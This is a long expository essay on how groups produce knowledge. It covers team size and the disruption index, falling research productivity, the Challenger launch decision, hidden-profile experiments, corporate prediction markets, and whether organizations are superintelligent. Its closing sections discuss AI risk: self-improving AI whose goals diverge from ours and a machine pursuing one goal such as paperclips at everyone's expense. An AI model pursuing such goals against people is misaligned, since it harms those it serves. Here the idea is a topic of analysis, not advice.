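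In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones examined whether a team's result follows its strongest or its weaker members. They estimated each scientist's usual citation impact and compared it with the impact of their joint papers. Teamwork brought a general bonus, but apart from that, a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' figures, which is nearer to the lowest figure than a plain average is. For two authors with figures of 2 and 8, the plain average is 5 and the harmonic average is 3.2. Weaker members therefore seem to limit a paper's impact even when a coauthor is strong. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that leading scientists keep their best ideas for projects with other leading scientists.

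### More to learn before starting

Teams may have grown because each scientist can master a smaller share of what is known. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). The collective-brain view holds that accumulated results make a society inventive, but those results also give every newcomer more to learn. People can study for longer or choose a narrower specialty, and specialists need colleagues with other skills. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to one account, Federico Faggin, who did turn it into one, was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

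Jones looked for these responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and solo inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The ages come from a public website that had birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors Jones looked up, and those inventors weren't a random sample. The other two trends don't depend on the age data.

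Patents that build on a larger tree of earlier patents tend to come from larger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and amusement device patents averaged 1.41. Yet inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones explains this by assuming that people choose fields partly for expected income. If drug research required five extra years of study and paid no better, few people would enter it. Inventors in fields with more to learn therefore study for about as long as everyone else, but each learns a smaller part of the field.

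If Jones is right, three people today may be doing what one well-read person could have done a century ago. The growth of teams would then not be evidence that groups have become better at making discoveries. Jones (2005) adds in *Age and Great Invention* that innovators are now productive for a shorter part of their lives. That loss is especially large if raw ability is greatest in youth.

### Do small teams disrupt?

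Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that opens up a subject from one that completes it. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, therefore used a disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had designed for patents. To calculate a paper's score, take every later paper that cites either the paper itself or something in its reference list. Let i be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. Then

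disruption = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Suppose ten later papers qualify. Six cite only the original paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score of 1 means that every qualifying paper cites the original paper and none cites its references.

An experiment that produced Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier, scores −0.58, which puts it in the bottom 3 percent of papers. It scores low because later papers that cite it nearly always cite Bose and Einstein as well. The work won a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

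Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that 8.6 percent of solo papers ranked among the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of papers by ten authors. But ten-author papers were more likely than solo papers to be among the most cited. Small teams tended to build on older and less popular ideas, while large teams tended to build on recent successes. The pattern also held when the same person moved between smaller and larger teams, so differences between the people on them don't fully explain it.

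### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts in scholarly practice* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) objects that the index falls automatically as reference lists get longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Each extra reference brings in later papers that cite that reference but not the article itself, which raises k. If a longer list added 90 such papers to the example above, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, even though scientists were using the paper exactly as before.

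Teams grew during the same decades, so large teams could seem less disruptive because their papers are more recent. People who favor small teams often contrast Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which is highly disruptive, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which isn't. But the DNA paper cited 6 earlier works, while the genome paper cited 452. Once Petersen and colleagues controlled for the numbers of references and citations, the effect of team size on disruption became tiny, and it turned positive for teams of eight or more.

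Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reply that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication, and that work by small teams takes longer to catch on. With a five-year window, Lin and colleagues also found that team size had a positive effect, but the effect became negative when they counted citations over ten years or more. Another reply, *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025), reports that the length of the reference list stops mattering after one controls for two other quantities, including a "burden factor". This reply is less convincing because, if longer lists increase the burden, holding the burden constant removes the effect that worries the critics.

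In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) analyzed the relationship between team size and disruption in 320 ways. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. They then discarded the versions they considered hard to defend, such as those with a five-year window or no allowance for differences between authors. Smaller teams were more disruptive in 58 of the 60 that remained.

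The effect was very small, however. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The score depended more on who the authors were. The difference between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30 percent of a standard deviation, about six times the effect of adding those five authors.

### Missing references

Researchers also dispute whether science as a whole has become less disruptive, as Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to missing data. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, the most disruptive score possible, if anyone cites it, and databases are more likely to lack the references of older papers. Holst's group checked 100 papers that its database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some.

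Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answer in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the fault lay in the critics' database. Of those 100 papers, 48 also appear in the Web of Science, the database Park and colleagues had used, and it properly records the references of 45 of them. The critics' data also included works that aren't research, such as 456 *For Dummies* guides and the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. When Park and colleagues removed everything without references from the critics' data, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

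This answers the complaint about missing references well, but it doesn't deal with longer reference lists. On that point, Park and colleagues have better support from studies that found a similar decline without using citations, for example by analyzing the text of papers.

Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about whether the index measures disruption at all. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that users of the index ignore how complicated citation is. A scientist may cite a paper out of politeness, or to attack it. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested several well-known versions and found that none met both of its standards. A funding agency would be unwise to choose between large and small teams based on this index, especially since the measured effect of team size is so small.

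### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists' deaths provide evidence of how much a field depends on one person, because the timing of a death usually has little to do with how the research is going. Comparing teams of different sizes can't show that dependence. *Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that after a star scientist died, the star's co-authors had a lasting drop of 5 to 8 percent in their quality-adjusted publications. The loss depended more on whether the co-author and the star had worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked in the same place.

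*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialties whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 percent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

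Many of the additional papers came from people who had worked in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, not because the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

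A star can therefore make close colleagues more productive while discouraging other people from trying different approaches. But these scientists died at an average age of about 61, when many had probably already made their main discoveries, so we can't use their deaths to estimate what physics would have lost if Einstein had died at 25. The results also may not apply to fields such as particle physics, where a few enormous teams do most of the work.

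### Eighteen times as many researchers

If discoveries depended only on the number of people looking for them, progress should have sped up enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The Jones here is Charles Jones, another economist. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), this is a decline of about 6.8 percent a year. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes the same economists as finding that research productivity in the American economy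 as a whole halves every 13 years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why anyone should expect a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling something. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling will add that many times more components to the same area than the first did. Measured by components added instead of percentage growth, each researcher has become well over a million times as productive. This is a fair objection to the claim that research has got worse, but the figures still contradict economic models in which a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate.

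Some of the additional researchers may be duplicating each other's work. Growth models allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, usually written λ:

new ideas per year = research productivity × (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, nobody duplicates work, so twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

| λ | Output with twice as many researchers | Output with 18 times as many |
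|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 18 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 8.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

The last column also shows how much of the fall in productivity remains after allowing for duplication. With λ at 0.5, for example, 18 times as many researchers should have made chips improve 4.2 times as fast. Chips improved at about the same rate, so something else must have made the work 4.2 times as hard. Duplication could explain the whole decline only if the additional researchers had contributed nothing.

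Estimating λ is difficult because the number of researchers and the stock of past discoveries have grown together, and either could have caused a fall in output per person. Benjamin Jones assumes a value between 0 and 1 in his model and doesn't estimate it. When the open-source teams that Gote's group studied doubled in size, their total output rose by 40 to 56 percent, which would imply a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. But those programmers worked on shared projects, whereas rival laboratories can make the same discovery without knowing about each other.

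### Why has output per researcher fallen?

One explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. The burden of knowledge has much the same effect on growth, since people need longer to learn enough to discover anything new. A second explanation is that science is badly organized. James Evans, who co-wrote the study of large and small teams, argues in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should act "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, disconnected projects.

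A third is that attention is limited. A field may be able to keep only a few dozen new ideas in general discussion, however many people work in it. If the number of good papers doubled, they would still compete for the same number of places. Wu and colleagues suggest that small teams get less recognition because their work catches on slowly and collective attention often moves on first.

Chips are a useful test of the third explanation because engineers can measure a chip's density whether or not anyone has cited the research behind it. Productivity fell in chip research too, so lack of recognition can't be the main cause unless engineers were overlooking results they could have used. Someone could check this by testing ideas from randomly chosen neglected papers. If many of them worked, lack of attention would be a serious bottleneck.

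If bad organization is to blame, laboratories organized differently should get different results on the same problem. Funders could test this by assigning grants to large and small teams by lottery and following the results for 20 years, judging them by working drugs or better crops instead of citations. The deaths of star scientists are fairly close to such an experiment, because a death changes who leads a field without changing what is left to discover. After these deaths, outsiders did more highly cited work, which suggests that organization matters. But the field's output rose by only a few percent, which is tiny compared with an eighteenfold fall in productivity.

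The first explanation fits the breadth of the decline, which Bloom and colleagues found across industries, products and firms. Private companies lose money when they organize research badly, so they have a strong reason to fix it. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found rising disruption in young fields such as artificial intelligence and fetal surgery, where easy discoveries should be more common. But young fields also have fewer established leaders for newcomers to challenge. A better test would be an old field that acquires a powerful new instrument, such as astronomy when it gets a new kind of telescope. The same people would still be in charge, but there would be new things to find. If the field's output per person jumped, a shortage of easy discoveries had probably been holding it back.

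## Why do organizations overlook what their own members know?

Organizations sometimes get things wrong even though one of their members knows the right answer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described a similar difficulty for whole economies. The knowledge needed to run an economy exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in separate people's heads, and no planner can bring it all together. Hayek thought prices partly solved this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never hear about the mine. An organization has few internal prices, so it depends mainly on people telling each other what they know.

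### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals had let hot gas through. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA against it because of the O-rings.

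The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that a ring has to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, and that cold rubber is hard. He compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring moved too slowly, the second might not seal either. After the 53-degree flight, he had found black soot between the rings.

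Thiokol faxed its charts, some of them handwritten, and the engineers presented them by telephone that evening. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Since October, he had been trying to get data on how rubber springs back when cold. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also come back with soot, which seemed to show that temperature wasn't the cause.

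That objection was based only on flights with damage. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern much clearer. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. People on the call could have worked this out from records they already had.

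Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch.

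Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready, but that evening its managers were trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they couldn't. No such proof was possible. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that five of the joints held the next day, so a "proof" that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

The people responsible for the launch never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to tell the shuttle program's manager, although his deputy had advised him to. In a call earlier that day, the deputy had understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while Reinartz had heard only questions. Senior managers also didn't know that O-ring damage had led to a formal restriction on launches in 1985, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The readiness reviews for Challenger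 filled several inches of paper and didn't mention the O-ring problem.

### Pressure or habit?

One explanation is that managers under schedule pressure overruled engineers who knew better. Boisjoly said he felt that pressure. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall center, reports that the Commission concluded managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

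The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). According to Psych Safety, a website on safety research, she argues that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. She blames "the normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept results that should have alarmed them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers kept making fixes to the joint and the shuttle kept coming back, until NASA regarded the damage as an acceptable risk. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds a second cause from Vaughan's book, that separate parts of the organization kept their knowledge to themselves.

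Each safe return was some evidence that the joint worked, but weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of 24 safe returns in a row. None of those flights had launched in weather nearly as cold, either.

The testimony fits Vaughan's account well. Mulloy's group believed it had plenty of margin, and Thiokol's managers remembered tests in which a ring still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Schedule pressure alone doesn't explain why they would risk an accident, which would delay the program far more than waiting for a warm day. But habit doesn't explain why the burden of proof shifted that night. Pressure probably caused the shift, and years of accepted damage made it seem reasonable.

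In 2003, foam insulation came off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat it mostly as a maintenance problem. Vaughan sees a similar decision process in both accidents. NASA had redesigned the booster joint after Challenger and flown 87 successful missions, but it apparently hadn't learned how to stop getting used to warning signs. Two accidents are limited evidence for that, especially since investigators study the anomalies that ended in disaster and nobody counts the ones that engineers were right to tolerate.

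### Facts that only one person has

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups lose information even when nobody has a schedule to keep. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The other information was neutral.

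In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, and a different two from everyone else. In some of these groups, the material made B look best to everyone, while in others half the members leaned towards B and half towards C. Each group still had all the facts between them, so the members could have discovered that A was best by sharing what they had read. Psychologists call this kind of situation a hidden profile.

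| What members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Part, favoring B | 25% | 24% |
| Part, favoring B or C | 21% | 12% |

When the facts were scattered, discussion didn't help. Seven of these 38 groups chose A, and all seven included at least two people who had preferred A from the start. After the discussion, members remembered more good points about the winner, most of which everyone had already known.

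Probability explains part of this. If each person in a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 percent of the time. In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows comes up 94 percent of the time, while a fact that only one person knows still comes up 30 percent of the time, so inviting more people to a meeting widens the gap.

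*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information. Groups choose badly even when their members' interests don't conflict. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and earned money for choosing well, but most groups chose an inferior option.

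Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion that contained all the facts. They hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the candidate they already preferred. This is closer to what happened at Thiokol, where the engineers said what they knew and the managers discounted it. The launch officials above them were more like students who never read the missing facts.

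These experiments are a worst case because the researchers arrange the information so that the facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice. When those facts favor the right choice, ignoring the rest does little harm, and we don't know how often real committees face a hidden profile. *Process gains in group decision making* also finds that groups choose better than their members did on average beforehand, though not as well as they could by pooling all their information. Believing that a correct answer exists may help. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this by giving students a murder mystery and telling only some groups that they had enough evidence to solve it.

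A group can also listen to everyone but give its best-informed member too little weight. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes pairs of people making perceptual judgments. Partners of similar ability did better together, but when one was much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member. This is what we'd expect if partners add up how confident each feels. If their individual sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity would be (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2. That is higher than the better partner's only if the other partner's sensitivity is more than about 41 percent of it.

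### Votes that contradict each other

Groups can go wrong even if everyone shares everything they know and votes honestly. Suppose three hospital managers agree to buy a scanner only if it is accurate enough and they can afford it.

| | Accurate enough? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bashir | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

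Each manager is consistent. But most think the scanner is accurate enough, most think the hospital can afford it, and most think the hospital shouldn't buy it, which contradicts the rule they all accept. This is called the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can guarantee consistent answers to every such set of questions if it accepts any consistent opinions, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

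The managers can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and working out the conclusion from those votes, or by voting only on the conclusion. Suppose each manager has an independent 70 percent chance of being right about each reason. If the scanner really is accurate and affordable, voting on the reasons leads them to buy it 61 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 49 percent. If it is neither, they correctly reject it 95 percent of the time by the first method and 98 percent by the second. Voting on the reasons therefore suits a hospital that badly needs a scanner, but one more worried about wasting money would do better to vote on the conclusion.

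Voting on conclusions also hides the reasons from anyone higher up. NASA's reviews had a similar effect. Each level certified to the next that its part was ready to fly, but didn't pass on the doubts about the O-rings.

In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks argued for a more general "independence thesis", which holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. They studied people who repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and see some of each other's results. Some ways of choosing work for a person alone but fail in a group, and others do the reverse.

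Kitcher's chemists illustrate both halves of the thesis. The 100 chemists have a 50 percent chance of finding the structure if they all sensibly choose X-rays, but an almost 80 percent chance if 47 of them stick with models for no good reason.

One could object that the sensible chemists aren't being sensible, because they ignore what everyone else is doing. Spreading out would solve the problem in this example, but each chemist would have to know what the others are doing and care whether the group finds the structure. An organization that trains its staff to reason better still has to arrange those two things separately.

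### Betting on the company's own projects

Prediction markets bring something like Hayek's prices into a company. Employees trade a contract that pays $1 if, say, a project finishes on time. A price of 80 cents implies about an 80 percent chance that it will. An engineer who thinks the chance is only 40 percent can sell the contract and expect to gain 40 cents, without persuading a manager or speaking up in a meeting. This reverses the incentive in a hidden profile, because facts that everyone knows are already in the price and traders can profit only from unshared ones.

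*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compares prediction-market prices at Google, Ford and a large producer of basic materials with forecasts by the companies' own experts.

| Company | What the market forecast | Squared error compared with the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly car sales | 26% lower |
| Google | Demand for its products | 27% lower |
| Materials producer | Economic figures | 8–9% lower |

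Ford's result is the most impressive because its experts' forecasts guided production. At the other two companies, the experts were only setting the ranges or thresholds for people to bet on, and may not have tried as hard. Ford's result is also the least certain, since a difference that large would appear about one time in ten if the market and the experts were equally good. A 26 percent drop in squared error means the typical miss was about 14 percent smaller, which is a useful but modest improvement.

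Google's markets were also biased toward optimism, especially about whether projects would finish on time, and people working on a project were more likely to bet on its success. But other knowledgeable employees bet against them, and the bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets, so their bets were far from independent.

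Markets are less suitable for a question like the one NASA faced. NASA had only hours to decide, few people understood the joint, and a bet on failure would have paid nothing if NASA had waited for warmer weather. Someone who correctly saw a one in ten chance of disaster would also lose the bet nine times in ten, and people might think them foolish for a long time before seeing that they were right.

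### Why do so few companies keep them?

Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital entry on corporations that companies seem to have little interest in improving their own thinking, since few of them run internal prediction markets. He suggests that the markets' forecasts may embarrass overconfident managers.

There is some evidence that managers find these markets embarrassing. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or limited after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a famous failure. But when a market at Google gave poor odds on filling an executive post that had been open for six quarters, a senior manager joked to the staff about the "lack of brown-nosing", changed the plan and filled the post that quarter.

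Cowgill and Zitzewitz also offer less embarrassing reasons for closing a market. Managers may already know about a project's problems and not want to discourage everyone working on it. A reliable forecast that a major project will fail is inside information, which could oblige a company to tell its shareholders or to bar employees from trading its stock. Google avoided markets on the figures that mattered most to its share price.

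Google's first market closed in 2011 for a different reason. Dan Schwarz writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that its creators had meant it to become a public product, but American gambling law stood in the way. Schwarz started a second market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. Managers who bought computers for Google's data centers mostly agreed that the market would improve their forecasts, but they didn't adopt it. Hundreds of people used those forecasts, and the managers cared more about being able to explain and adjust them than about making them more accurate. At Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, an executive told Schwarz that a market would help divisions share safety figures, but that his division was trying to restrict those figures.

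An internal market can also have the wrong questions. Google's employees were betting on its own language models in 2022 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives rushed to respond. People who worked closely with such models were much less surprised. Executives could have learned what these people knew from the market, but its questions were about Google's next model and not its competitors'. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) considers whether an internal market would suit the lending company Upstart, and Schwarz draws on it to argue that a market has to cost less than its information is worth. That is hard to achieve when somebody has to write hundreds of questions and persuade busy people to bet on them.

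Lack of interest is therefore only part of the explanation. Cowgill and Zitzewitz list more than thirty other organizations that have tried prediction markets, including NASA. Organizations also improve their thinking in other ways, as Apollo's managers did when they adopted the Air Force's system for controlling changes. A fairer test of Yudkowsky's claim would be whether companies track the accuracy of their managers' forecasts. This would take only a spreadsheet, with no traders, prizes or legal advice on gambling, so cost can't explain a company's refusal to do it.

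## Could enough ordinary minds, well organized, match a superior one?

Yudkowsky's point about prediction markets is part of a wider dispute. Some people think organizations are already superintelligent, while others think ordinary minds could collectively become so if somebody found a good enough way to divide the thinking among them. Yudkowsky doubts both claims.

### Have we had superintelligences all along?

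People who worry about AI often argue that a clever enough machine would start making itself cleverer, with disastrous results if its goals differed from ours. Benthall, in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, applies the same argument to organizations, counting their computers as part of them. Economists routinely describe firms as having preferences, and firms can be vastly better than individuals at what they set out to do. They can also pay to improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying computing power or funding AI research. If so, superhuman minds with strange goals already exist, and the "mean" ones deserve some of the worry now directed at future machines.

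Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute on AI risk, told Benthall that a superhuman intelligence would have to match people at nearly everything, including composing music and proving theorems, and that no organization does. He added that the brains in an organization have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answers that an organization with no interest in music shouldn't be judged less intelligent for composing badly, and that many organizations have warehouses full of computers.

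Neither answer quite works. If only the skills that serve one's goals count, Deep Blue would count as broadly intelligent, because its only goal was to win at chess. The more an organization relies on computers to think, the less we can learn from its success about organizing people.

MacIver, in *How to build a superintelligence*, thinks people have been able to build superintelligences for about 100,000 years, because groups can reason through tasks well beyond any one member. But MacIver thinks we hardly ever design groups for this purpose. One exception was an experiment by the design researcher Nigel Cross, in which people played the part of the computer in a computer-aided design system. The system worked much better when the "computer" produced ideas and the designers criticized them than the other way round. According to MacIver, the software industry then did the opposite, and the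 researchers threw away a system they had built in a day, though it was in some ways better than anything since. The computer designer Danny Hillis also regards corporations and nation-states as existing superintelligences.

Cross's experiment is a good reason to think we could organize groups better. But a decent trivia team could meet MacIver's standard, whereas no existing group meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The dispute is therefore partly about what "superintelligence" means and partly about whether better design could get a group from MacIver's standard to Bostrom's.

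The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares the goals of companies and AI, not how well they think. Both, he says, might pursue a single goal, such as money or paperclips, at the expense of everything else people value. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander accepts the likeness but objects to using it to dismiss fears about AI. He argues that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but the resemblance doesn't mean nobody will ever build one.

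### What a company can't change about itself

If companies were self-improving superintelligences, we would expect them to have improved enormously by now. Bostrom estimates, in a passage Pollock quotes, that the vast effort people put into making organizations and networks more efficient raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. At 2 percent, capacity doubles every 35 years. Some of that effort only keeps organizations from getting worse as conditions change, and no reform can make their members work faster than humans can.

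Yudkowsky's explanation in the Arbital entry is that a company consists almost entirely of people, and it can train, replace or rearrange them but can't rewrite how they think. An AI might improve its own basic algorithms and then use the better ones to look for further improvements. It might also grow into a single larger mind, while a company that wants more brainpower has to hire more people, who have to communicate in words. Yudkowsky expects companies that try to improve their own thinking to produce more internal regulations rather than better executives.

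A company's members also want different things. An executive may pass up a profitable plan because they could be prosecuted for it. Bostrom suggests that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, would avoid this problem. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that if people could copy minds as software, evolutionary pressure would favor groups of copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

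A group of copies of one mind would cooperate better than any company, but its members would also tend to make the same mistakes. The copies would have to become different from one another to be useful critics, and they might then start to disagree about goals too.

Some of Benthall's readers thought AI would meet diminishing returns as it grew, as companies do, because clusters of computers have overheads too. One reader replied that some computer systems scale extremely well. In a suitably designed database, the work of finding a record grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so going from a million records to a trillion doubles the work per search. Engineers could "run out of planet" to build computers from before the system became too slow. The skeptics answered that many problems don't split up like a database, and that signals can't travel faster than light, which is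 one reason Google and Amazon already keep data centers in different parts of the world.

AI will probably meet diminishing returns, but another reader pointed out that returns have been diminishing for centuries, and humanity did extraordinarily well during that time. The database is also a divisible task, and companies are good at those too. Yudkowsky's case depends more on an AI's ability to improve the individual mind. That may also have diminishing returns, but we can't learn from the record of companies how soon they would set in, because no company has been able to try this.

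### Splitting a question among helpers

A comment on an article by AISafety.info suggests that a clever enough organization of human-level minds could imitate a greater mind. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, had proposed a way to attempt this in *Capability amplification* (2016). He wanted to define good behavior for AI systems with better judgment than ours. He started with a weak helper and asked what someone could do with many copies of it, rather than describing good behavior directly.

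Suppose the helper doesn't know whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The person in charge asks one copy how to measure solubility, and it answers that solubility is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Another copy says that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and a third says that it dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can now work out that sugar is about six times as soluble, which no copy knew.

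Christiano writes A for the helper and A⁺ for this combination of a person and many copies of A. The person can then use copies of A⁺ as helpers, which gives A⁺⁺, and so on. The full process is a tree of questions. If everyone who receives a question asks ten smaller ones, the ninth level below the original has a billion questions.

An AI would learn from examples to give the answers the group would have given, so nobody would have to work through the whole tree each time. The AI could then become the helper for the next round. Training needs a great many examples, so each has to be short. Christiano took one day as a convenient limit on how long a person could work.

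He also looked for tasks that no such arrangement could do, which he called obstructions. For example, an answer might depend on what somebody would value after a week of reflection. If each helper lasts only one day, none can reflect for a week, and adding more helpers doesn't change that.

Christiano thought the most interesting obstacle was an idea slightly too complicated for any one helper to understand. He gave the example of people writing a textbook on general relativity when each has only one day to work and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps none of them could learn the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would somehow have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. He admitted that this sounded hard.

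### Could one-day workers invent the wheel?

Yudkowsky made the same point in 2018 with the example of Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. It helps to know how the effect of changing one number depends on each of the others, but for a million numbers, recording this takes a table of a trillion entries, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimization gets much of the benefit without writing out the table.

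Yudkowsky imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. An analogy to acceleration could give them a feel for second derivatives. But he knew of no analogy that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for them to use it in a design, and he couldn't see how any number of them would invent it. He also understood Christiano to be starting with helpers less able than the average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

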